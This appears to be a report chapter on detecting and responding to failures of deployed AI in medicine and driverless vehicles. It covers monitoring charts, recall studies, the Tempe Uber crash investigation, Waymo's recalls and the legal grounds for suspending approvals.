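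where yₜ is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. A wrong prediction raises the chart by 0.9. A right one lowers it by 0.1, though never below zero. If the first prediction is wrong, the chart stands at 0.9. Five right predictions bring it down to 0.4, and another wrong one takes it to 1.3. The chart raises an alarm when it passes a limit, say 5.

While the program is right 95 per cent of the time, the chart stays near zero, because without its floor it would fall by an average of 0.05 per patient. With this alarm limit, false alarms would be more than 10,000 patients apart on average. If the NPV drops to 80 per cent, the chart rises by an average of 0.1 per patient and gives an alarm after about 50 patients.

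Because the chart has a floor at zero, it shows the largest excess of errors counted from any earlier starting point, so nobody has to guess when a decline began. Without the floor, a thousand patients at 95 per cent would leave the chart near −50, and the program could then perform badly for 500 patients before the chart returned to zero. A count over a fixed period, like the lane-entry counts for vehicle fleets, can dilute a recent decline with earlier good results.

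To correct for treatment, analysts divide yₜ for each untreated patient by the probability that the patient would go without the drug, and set yₜ to zero for treated patients. If that probability is one in four, an untreated patient with a correct prediction lowers the chart by 3.1, and every treated patient raises it by 0.9. The average change at 95 per cent is still −0.05, but the chart fluctuates much more, so the limit must be higher to avoid false alarms and a real decline takes longer to detect.

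### Results on simulated patients

Feng and colleagues tested the methods on simulated patients. After 500 patients, they raised the risk of nausea in 40 per cent of the population, either with or without the drug. The increase was 10 per cent in some runs and 20 per cent in others. They set each chart's limit to keep the chance of a false alarm over 4,000 time points to 10 per cent.

Charts that did not correct for the effect of treatment performed poorly. Among those that did, the ones that checked for overly extreme predictions detected the change best, followed by the ones that monitored subgroups. Randomising treatment sped up detection when the risk had changed for patients who received the drug, but slowed it when the risk had changed for those who did not, because ordinary practice left more patients untreated than randomisation did.

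The subgroup results are an optimistic guide to detecting unforeseen failures because Feng and colleagues chose the failure themselves, as researchers do in most tests of runtime monitors. They monitored two subgroups, one of which was the group whose risk they had changed. They note that detection depends on how well the monitored subgroups match the affected one. The strictest test can also raise an alarm because the program was inaccurate for some small group from the start. They leave delayed outcomes to future work, although delay is one of the main problems in practice.

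### Recalls and adverse-event reports

*Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a count in which only about 9 per cent of FDA-approved healthcare AI included plans for surveillance after deployment. Much of the public evidence about failures therefore comes from recalls and from voluntary or legally required reports.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database. Nearly all had reached the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one and need not test it prospectively on people. Sixty devices had a total of 182 recalls, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. Forty-three per cent of the recalls came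 within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that the 510(k) process may miss early failures, and propose clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data.

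A newer analysis makes the link with missing validation less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled. Companies had recalled 7.8 per cent of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 per cent of those with one. But they had also recalled 12.1 per cent of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1 per cent of standalone software. After adjustment for this and other differences, missing information about clinical studies was associated with only a 1.39-fold higher recall rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.84 to 3.52. Lee and colleagues had adjusted for medical specialty and type of company, but not for hardware. Some of the association they found may therefore reflect the type of product, although 43 recalled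 devices are too few to be sure.

Ren and colleagues also searched the FDA's database of adverse-event reports and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 826 of the 903 devices, but those 826 included 22 of the 43 recalled devices. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that a device is safe, even though matching by name may have missed some reports.

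Passive reporting works only if someone notices a problem, suspects the device and takes the time to report it. Nurses at Michigan noticed the excess alerts because each one interrupted their work. But nobody is notified when an alert fails to appear, which is what happened in most of the sepsis cases in the earlier Michigan evaluation. The reports also can't give a failure rate, because they don't include how many patients clinicians used the device on. Recall counts are incomplete too. Lee and colleagues had to leave out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so if a company corrects a dangerous error in a routine update, the error is never counted.

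### The FDA's search for methods

In 2025, the FDA asked companies, hospitals and the public how they measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that many evaluations rely on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as patients and clinical practice change. The agency's questions included which data sources people use, what triggers a closer investigation, and how they define and respond to a decline in performance. It did not ask about the legal grounds for withdrawing a device. The FDA accepted comments until 1 December 2025 and said the request was for discussion only and proposed no policy.

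Researchers proposed partial answers in 2026. Wong and colleagues recommended that each hospital validate the new sepsis model on its own patients. Ren and colleagues called for a unified surveillance framework because American and European sources had flagged largely different devices. In a Stanford University policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that signals when confidence in a radiology program's output is low. They also suggest that policymakers consider requiring vendors to monitor their products after deployment. Such a monitor can work before outcomes are known, but a hospital would still have to check some unflagged cases, as with runtime monitors in cars.

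## What accident and incident investigations have uncovered

Monitoring covers many events but records little about each one, whereas investigators study a single event in detail. They reconstruct it from recordings and interviews, work out which assumption in the design or operation was false, and then look for other places where people rely on the same assumption. For example, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, investigated a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. It found that the test car's safety depended on a person staying alert while software drove. The NTSB also found that drivers had relied too much on automation in two crashes of ordinary cars with driver assistance.

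### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The car was a development vehicle with a human operator, not an approved product, and Arizona had not required Uber to seek permission to test it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the software's actions from its logs.

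| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
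| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors had detected the woman in good time. To predict where she would go, the software used her earlier positions and the usual goal of the type of object it classified her as. But it discarded the earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object even though she had been walking steadily across the road. The software assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. It expected a bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along the lane. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from the person's movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did in this case.

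With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent, but it then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. The same risk makes novelty detectors hard to use in cars. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her. By the end of the delay, the braking that the software was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision. In that situation, it was designed to alert the operator and slow the car gradually, not to brake hard to reduce the impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian.

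The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency brake, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit had no way to rank conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated the crash with the factory brake active, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

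Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. At 11.2 miles a lap, that is about 560,000 miles, over which human drivers would cause about 0.006 deaths on average. That no one had died earlier was therefore almost no evidence of safety. An engineer could have found the gap without any driving by checking the prediction rules against a person crossing mid-block.

### CAST and the search for a root cause

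The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. A company that acted only on the probable cause might dismiss the operator and change nothing else.

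MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* calls this trap "root cause seduction". Believing in a single root cause gives people an illusion of control. They fix the symptom but not the process that produced it, and have the same accident again. Someone searching for a root cause typically asks "why?" repeatedly, follows one chain of events backwards and stops at a cause that seems fixable. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) as an alternative. It has five steps, shown here with the NTSB's findings from Tempe.

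1. **Collect the basic facts.** Investigators define the system, the hazard and the safety constraint that failed, and list the events without judging anyone. The list raises questions, such as why the software predicted that a walking person would stand still.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a map of who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback they receive. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe the same kind of map in STPA, a related method for finding hazards before an accident. In Tempe, the software controlled the brakes, the operator supervised the software, managers supervised the operator, and the state had authority over the company.
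3. **Examine each controller.** Investigators ask what each one should have done, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable at the time. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and people monitor automation less carefully the more rarely it fails. Managers had video of operators but seldom watched it, although they had caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule in the preceding year.
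4. **Look for flaws in the structure as a whole.** These include poor communication, a weak safety culture and gradual changes that remove safeguards. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division and no formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars.
5. **Recommend changes and check that they work.** The NTSB addressed recommendations to NHTSA, Arizona, an association of state vehicle authorities, and Uber.

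Much of what CAST looks for is already in the NTSB report, so a thorough conventional investigation can reach similar findings. CAST has the advantage of making investigators examine managers and regulators even when an operator's mistake seems to explain the accident. But it is slower, and it produces a long list of flaws without showing how much each contributed, so the company still has to decide which to fix first.

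### School buses and a rule with a side effect

In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. Waymo's software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that change, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make the car drive on. The feature had not caused this before the release.

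The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's field monitoring picked it up, but the company only later identified it as the first of a series. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the agency to open an inquiry on 17 October. Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, also filmed the incidents there, according to Good Morning America.

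Waymo updated all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November and decided on a recall in December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions related to the fault. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that when Waymo announced the recall, its safety chief also said that its cars had "12 times fewer" injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that figure is right, a system with a low overall crash rate can still have a specific defect.

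Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the company updated their software. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, five of them after Waymo's letter of 5 November about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Those five may have involved cars without the update, which did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November, but CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reported another incident on 1 December. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children board and leave buses. Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would comply in an email from NHTSA, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, and Waymo refused.

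An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

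The November repair corrected how the software ranked two rules, but it could not prevent a person from giving a wrong answer. The assumption that failed, similar to the one in Tempe, was that a human would catch what the software could not resolve.

Later in 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the repair had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying most of the incidents happened after the repair date. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations may reflect better driving, but a citation also requires a camera or a police officer to record the violation.

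### Dead traffic lights and deep water

The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 put out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars made many long stops. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and that a surge of these requests had caused a backlog. By this account, the company had planned for a dead light but had not prepared adequately for so many at once.

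The size of such a backlog depends on how many requests arrive together. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, with ten requests a minute, almost no car waits. If a power cut raises the number to 100 a minute, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, a new request has 600 others ahead of it and waits 15 minutes. Repeatedly testing one car at one dead light would not reveal this problem.

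On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. The perception software had worked, but on faster roads the car did not necessarily stop for deep water. The error was in the vehicle's required behaviour (specification level 4).

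Waymo restricted operations the same day as an interim measure, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood. Four days later it decided to recall all 3,791 of its driverless systems, including some that dated from March 2022. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, noted that Waymo was still developing the final remedy and would have to describe it in an amended report.

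### Who did not know

People had known about all these hazards for decades. The table lists each hazard alongside what the people responsible seem to have missed. The entries on what they missed are partly inference, because the companies have not published their scenario lists or internal hazard analyses.

| Case | Familiar hazard | What people apparently missed | Was there a written scenario? | First signal |
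|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | People crossing mid-block | Each change of classification erased the person's track | In operator training, but the software had no such goal for pedestrians | Phone violations had exposed weak supervision; no earlier sign of the software fault is on record |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Children near a stopped bus | A new prediction method would set off an old feature | Very likely, since the cars stopped or slowed at first | Field monitoring, then media reports |
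| School bus, January 2026 | The same | A remote agent could give the wrong answer | For the bus, yes; for a wrong answer, unclear | Earlier violations after the repair |
| Power cut | Dead traffic lights | Many cars would need help at the same time | For a single light, by Waymo's account | Cars stopped in the street |
| Flooded road | Deep water | Slowing down was not enough | Probably, since the software could detect floodwater | One empty car |

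Uber knew about the kind of situation that led to the Tempe crash, so it was not an unknown unknown. The company used motorised dummies on a closed course to teach its operators to expect jaywalking pedestrians, and operators said they met such pedestrians routinely. Yet Uber did not design its software to account for them. Power cuts and floods are also too ordinary to be called unknown unknowns, although Waymo may not have foreseen how its whole fleet would behave during one.

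The school-bus fault of autumn 2025 fits the term best. The hazard was familiar, but nothing in the recall report suggests that anyone had expected the new prediction method to interact with the old feature. The term still fits imperfectly, because the fault came with an update made after California first approved Waymo's service.

A hazard list that included pedestrians, school buses, dead traffic lights and floods would have looked complete in each of these cases. Adding stranger scenarios would not have helped much. More useful tests would have combined familiar elements, such as repeating old school-bus scenarios after each change to the prediction software, simulating a power cut that affects the entire fleet, or having a remote agent deliberately give a wrong answer.

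### Hindsight, selection and company data

These proposals are easy to make after the event. Investigators who know how a sequence ended tend to overestimate how clear the warning signs were, and they may judge people for missing something that was one possibility among hundreds. A fairer test is whether someone had written the danger down beforehand. Uber had done so in its training programme. For the flooded road, the only evidence is that Waymo described its new restrictions as "additional", which suggests that it already had some for bad weather.

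Hindsight also affects claims about repairs. Uber reran the Tempe crash in simulation with software from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber had changed the software after studying that crash, and it ran the simulation itself, so the result is weak evidence of how the new version would handle a different pedestrian on a different road. An independent test supports the separate claim about the factory brake. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a standard Volvo, which either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

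The cases investigators choose are not typical of all failures. The NTSB examined the Tempe crash in great detail because someone had died. The school-bus violations came to light partly because the buses carried cameras, whereas cyclists usually have no camera to record a car passing too closely. Case reports, like adverse-event reports, rarely give a rate, so the 19 violations in Austin don't show whether Waymo's cars did worse than human drivers. Waymo compared its record with human violation rates before deciding on the recall, but the recall report doesn't give the figures.

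Investigators depend heavily on what companies give them. Manufacturers write their own recall reports, and Waymo left the cause blank in its report on flooding. In 2023 the California DMV accused another robotaxi company, Cruise, of withholding part of a crash video. In Tempe the NTSB had evidence beyond the software logs Uber supplied. The Volvo's own recorders held separate data, and the police obtained records from the video-streaming companies. The operator had told investigators that she was using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradicted this, and the streaming records showed that her account had been playing a programme throughout the trip.

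### Why investigate near misses

Investigating events that caused no harm reduces the selection problem and can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt. Cooke (2003) argues in *Learning from Incidents* that many disasters happened because organisations ignored earlier, smaller incidents. More recent industry guidance from the Energy Institute, *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026), reports that regulators in several countries still doubt how well organisations learn, and recommends that operators set clear priorities for which incidents to investigate, including near misses.

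The first school-bus event caused no collision and led to no citation, but Waymo later traced it to the same fault as the others. Investigating such near misses can reveal a fault before it causes a collision. If one illegal pass in a thousand ended with a car hitting a child, a company that waited for a collision before investigating would allow a thousand illegal passes on average. By investigating the first pass, it could find the fault 999 passes earlier.

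No company can investigate every hard stop in this depth, so it needs a way to choose. A better criterion than damage is whether the event contradicts something in the safety case or is hard to explain, much like Koopman's test for a surprise. Ranking events by damage would put the flooded road near the bottom, since the car was empty, but by this criterion a car that detects deep water and drives into it deserves a full investigation even if it comes out undamaged.

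Near misses can also be misread. An event may end harmlessly because a safeguard worked, and a company that treats every such event as a failure will waste effort and may remove a useful precaution. Investigators therefore have to establish what prevented the harm and whether it would do so again. In the school-bus recall, Waymo pointed out that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. In one of the Austin incidents, a student was still in the road as the car drove by, so the student's safety depended on that ability.

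## Written rules for suspending or withdrawing an approval

An authority often has to decide whether a system may keep running before investigators can explain what went wrong. The law determines what the authority must show before acting, how fast it can act, and whether it can stop only part of a service. American, European and British laws on vehicles and medical devices do not make an unforeseen failure a separate ground for action, so officials have to apply a general test such as "unreasonable risk" or "serious risk".

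### California's permit for driverless services

A company needs a deployment permit from the California DMV to run a commercial driverless service in the state. Article 3.8 of the state's regulations, which the DMV's *Order to Adopt* revised in April 2026, contains two procedures for suspending or revoking that permit.

Under the slower procedure, the DMV gives the company 30 days' written notice. The ten grounds include lapsed insurance, incorrect or misleading information in any submission, and failure to answer a request for information. The broadest ground is any other good cause to find an "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". If the company asks for a hearing within ten days of receiving the order, the DMV must hold the hearing before the order takes effect.

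Under the other procedure, the DMV's order takes effect immediately. The nine grounds for it include undisclosed driving functions, misrepresented safety information, an open federal recall of the driving system, and an "imminent hazard". The company has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request, but the order stays in force in the meantime.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.7, the testing rules, defines an imminent hazard as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood that someone may suffer a severe injury unless operations stop or shrink before an investigation of the risk can finish. The definition does not require that an injury has happened or that the DMV knows the cause. Both points matter for an unforeseen failure, which nobody can explain at first.

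The older wording of *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, in the California Code of Regulations, allowed an immediate suspension if the DMV judged from the cars' performance that they were "not safe for the public's operation". The new test is more exact and perhaps harder to meet, because a fleet that causes many minor collisions might be unsafe in the old sense without making a severe injury likely. But the DMV can now deal with such a fleet by giving notice, on a general ground of unacceptable risk that the old 30-day procedure lacked.

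The discretion this leaves is open to interpretation because, as the law firm Covington points out, the regulations do not define "unreasonable risk". The general ground in the 30-day procedure also refers to the risk from "autonomous vehicle testing", although Article 3.8 governs commercial service. Covington reads the revocation powers as covering both, but a company could contest that.

The burden of proof at a hearing has also changed. A company challenging an immediate suspension used to have to show why the suspension should not continue. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* records that the agency removed the clauses imposing that burden, which leaves the question of who bears it largely to general administrative law. Once an order is in force, however, the company has to satisfy the DMV that it has dealt with the deficiencies.

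### Restricting part of a service

Before April 2026 the DMV's only formal option was to stop a company's operations altogether. It can now order fewer cars in an area, a smaller ODD (excluding, for example, a district, a type of road or bad weather), shorter hours, a test driver or support worker on board, or other restrictions. It can impose any of these immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. According to the California State Assembly paper, the new powers mirror a voluntary 50 per cent cut in fleet size that the DMV had to negotiate with the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from freeways but let the company's service on surface streets continue.

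The choice of measure depends on what officials know about the problem. Excluding a type of road is effective if they know where the hazard arises, even if they don't know why. Halving the fleet roughly halves the number of dangerous encounters but leaves the risk of each one unchanged, so it is a crude response to most defects, though it does help when many cars cause trouble together, as they did in the San Francisco power cut. A person on board can catch errors whose cause is unknown, but the Tempe crash showed how unreliable a bored supervisor can be.

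To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data describing how it has addressed the deficiencies. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The regulation sets no minimum test distance for this, although a company that wants to add a new type of road to its permit must first drive at least 25,000 autonomous test miles (10,000 for low-speed vehicles and 250,000 for heavy trucks). Even 25,000 miles without a failure is modest evidence, because by the rule of three it shows only that the failure rate is below about one per 8,300 miles.

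A company can trigger the recall ground by being candid about a defect. Waymo's flooding recall of April 2026 covered its whole fleet and began before the final remedy was ready. While such a recall is open, the DMV may suspend every affected car in California without showing anything else, though it need not. A company unsure whether an odd event amounts to a defect therefore has some reason to postpone the decision, because it must send the DMV a copy of any federal defect report the day it files.

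The DMV has other ways to learn of a problem. It can demand information based on a credible report from the public or from "publicly accessible platforms", which would include a video on social media. It can ask about every incident of the same type and for the software version of each car. When it suspects an imminent hazard, it can shorten the deadline for a reply.

### Federal recalls without prior approval

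American federal law has no equivalent of the California permit. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which set no minimum driving ability for automated systems. Covington adds that for nearly a decade NHTSA has encouraged companies to submit voluntary safety self-assessments, which the agency does not approve.

NHTSA therefore acts after release. It opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the vehicle's launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times. Under the federal vehicle safety statute, a manufacturer must recall vehicles that have a safety-related defect. It must report the defect within five working days of deciding that one exists. If the manufacturer denies that there is a defect, NHTSA has to investigate, hear the manufacturer's arguments and be ready to prove the defect in court.

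A 1975 appeals court decision, *United States v. General Motors*, makes that proof easier because the government does not have to identify the engineering cause. It can establish a defect by showing a significant number of failures in normal use. This helps when a neural network's failures are unexplained, but less so when they are rare, since a single strange event may not amount to a significant number.

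A recall obliges the manufacturer to inform owners and provide a free remedy, but it does not by itself take any vehicle off the road. Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 concerned a software update that the company had finished installing in November. Federal law gives regulators broad power to make companies correct defects, but only weak power to stop a service while a company looks for the correction. State permits fill part of that gap in California.

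### FDA withdrawal and mandatory recall

The FDA can withdraw its premarket approval of a high-risk medical device under 21 CFR 814.46 if the device is unsafe or ineffective when used as labelled, or if new information, taken together with the original evidence, shows that there is no longer reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. It can also withdraw approval if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or if conditions attached to the approval were not met. The FDA must offer the company a hearing before it withdraws approval.

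The new-information ground fits unforeseen failures well, because the FDA only has to show that the original case for approval no longer holds, not that the device has injured anyone. But the regulation applies only to premarket approvals, and nearly all AI devices have reached the market through the 510(k) pathway instead.

The FDA can order a recall of those devices under section 518(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It must first find a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious adverse health consequences or death. The first order requires the company to stop distributing the device and to notify users. The FDA can extend the order to a recall after giving the company a chance to be heard. A program that slowly becomes less accurate may do a good deal of harm before anyone can show that it meets the standard for an order.

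### European and British law

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 73, the provider must report any serious incident, such as serious harm to someone's health, as soon as it establishes a link with the system or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone died. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which protects evidence that a software update might otherwise erase.

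Under Article 79, a national authority evaluates systems that present a risk. If it finds that a system breaches the Act, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company does not comply, the authority can ban or restrict the system. Article 82 may matter more for unforeseen failures, because it lets the authority demand measures even when a system meets every requirement but is dangerous in a situation that nobody listed.

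Most of this has no practical effect yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Even then, the Act will largely not apply to road vehicles and aircraft. Article 2 leaves them to their own legislation, though the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under that legislation.

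Regulation 2018/858 governs type approval for cars. If a national authority finds that a vehicle presents a serious risk to health or safety, it must require the manufacturer to take corrective measures without delay. Serious risk and non-compliance are separate grounds, so the authority can require measures even for a car that matches its approved type exactly. If the manufacturer does too little, or the risk calls for rapid action, the authority can restrict sales and registrations or order a recall. Each member state decides whether a driverless service may run on its roads.

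The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will create authorisations for self-driving vehicles. Once the scheme starts, the minister will be able to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, for example if the vehicle no longer drives safely and legally on its own. The Act requires safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false safety information. In June 2025 the government planned to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026.

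| Law | Trigger | Who must show what | Speed | Scope | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, with notice | Unreasonable risk, incorrect information, other breaches | DMV: good cause or a listed breach | 30 days | Whole permit or part of the service | Company satisfies DMV that it has dealt with the deficiencies |
| California, immediate | Imminent hazard, open recall, misrepresentation | DMV: one of the grounds; hearing afterwards | At once | The same, but only affected cars for a recall | The same |
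| US vehicle safety law | Safety-related defect | NHTSA: the defect, if the maker contests it | Report within 5 working days of the maker's decision; no fixed limit for a dispute | All vehicles with the defect | Free remedy |
| FDA withdrawal | Unsafe device, new information, untrue statement | FDA: one of the grounds | After offer of a hearing | Premarket approval | New approval |
| FDA mandatory recall | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | FDA: that probability | Stop order first, recall later | Affected devices | Corrected device |
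| EU AI Act, Article 79 | Risk together with a breach of the Act | National authority: both, after an evaluation | At most 15 working days to comply | National market first, then the EU | System that complies |
| EU type approval | Serious risk or non-compliance | National authority: either, after an evaluation | Without delay for serious risk | Sale, registration, recall | Risk removed |
| UK Act | Vehicle no longer meets the test or its conditions | Minister: the failure | Normally after notice | Authorisation, whole or varied | Minister lifts the suspension |

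### Five kinds of criterion

Behind the legal wording are five reasons for acting against a system. Each detects some failures and overlooks others.

| Criterion | What it catches | What it misses | Where the law uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | A defect that could kill, even after one event | Frequent minor harm; dangerous events that look trivial | California's imminent hazard; FDA recall; serious risk in EU vehicle law |
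| Rate of harm | A system that is worse than the alternative overall | Rare failures; defects hidden in a good average | US defect law; the British comparison with human drivers |
| False assumption in the safety case | A gap in the argument before anyone is hurt | Anything the safety case does not state clearly | FDA's new-information ground; indirectly in California |
| Recurrence after repair | A wrong diagnosis or an incomplete fix | Every first failure | Seldom a separate ground; evidence of risk |
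| Misleading the regulator | Evidence that officials can't trust | Honest ignorance | California; FDA; the British Act |

The laws mostly define severity by what could have happened rather than what did. Waymo stressed that the freeway incidents behind the November 2026 order caused no injuries or collisions. That is relevant, but it does not rebut a finding of imminent hazard, which concerns what could happen next. An authority that waited for actual harm would learn about dangerous defects only after people had been hurt.

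None of these laws sets a numerical rate of harm at which an approval ends. Such a rate would need a denominator, such as miles driven. The Los Angeles Times reported that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, while its own analysis of federal data found a falling crash rate per million miles. A threshold on the number of accidents would have penalised the company for growing, but a threshold on the rate would not have caught a new defect that added a few events to a large total.

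The criterion most relevant to unforeseen failures is a false assumption, because these failures usually contradict something the developers took for granted. California now requires a safety case, and its description may include how testing covers "unknown unsafe scenarios", but Article 3.8 does not list a refuted safety case as a ground for suspension. The DMV could perhaps suspend a permit for "incorrect or misleading information" in the application. The word "incorrect" does not imply intent, so it might cover an assumption the company sincerely believed. However, that reading would give companies a reason to write safety cases too vague for any event to contradict. A false-assumption criterion works only if the authority requires definite claims, such as safety performance indicators with thresholds, when it grants the permit.

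Recurrence after repair is strong evidence because a company that declares a fault repaired is predicting that the same kind of event will become rare. Article 3.8 does not name recurrence as a ground, but in November 2026 the DMV based its finding of imminent hazard on recurring incursions into construction zones after earlier corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

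Misleading the regulator matters because officials depend on company data, whereas the other criteria directly concern how the system drives. If a company has cut the worst seconds out of one video, officials have less reason to believe its mileage, its incident counts or its account of a repair. They then have to treat the risk as more uncertain, which can justify a suspension even if the incident itself would not.

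### Weighing harm against a false alarm

An authority that suspects a hazard can make two mistakes. It can let a dangerous system run, or it can stop a safe one. Let q be the probability that the hazard is real, and H the harm expected during the investigation if it is real and the cars keep running. Let B be the benefit lost while they stand still, and C the extra cost if the alarm turns out to be false, such as needless engineering work. Measured in one unit, stopping is better on average if

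qH > B + (1 − q)C

which is the same as

q > (B + C) / (H + C)

Suppose H is ten serious injuries, B is three and C is one. The authority should then stop the whole service if it judges the probability that the hazard is real to be above 4/11, or 36 per cent, even if it thinks the hazard is less likely than not.

A partial restriction can be justified at a lower probability than a full suspension. Suppose freeways account for a tenth of the fleet's miles and the hazard exists only there. A freeway ban then prevents the same ten injuries, but B and C fall to a tenth of their earlier values, 0.3 and 0.1. The threshold falls to 0.4/10.1, or about 4 per cent. An official who is 15 per cent sure should therefore ban freeway driving and let the rest of the service continue, but should do nothing if full suspension is the only option.

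The result depends on knowing where the hazard is. If half the harm would occur on other roads, the freeway ban prevents only five injuries. The ban is still worthwhile above about 8 per cent, but full suspension becomes the best choice above 61 per cent, compared with 36 per cent when a ban was not an option. A power to restrict should therefore lead an authority to intervene earlier and suspend less often.

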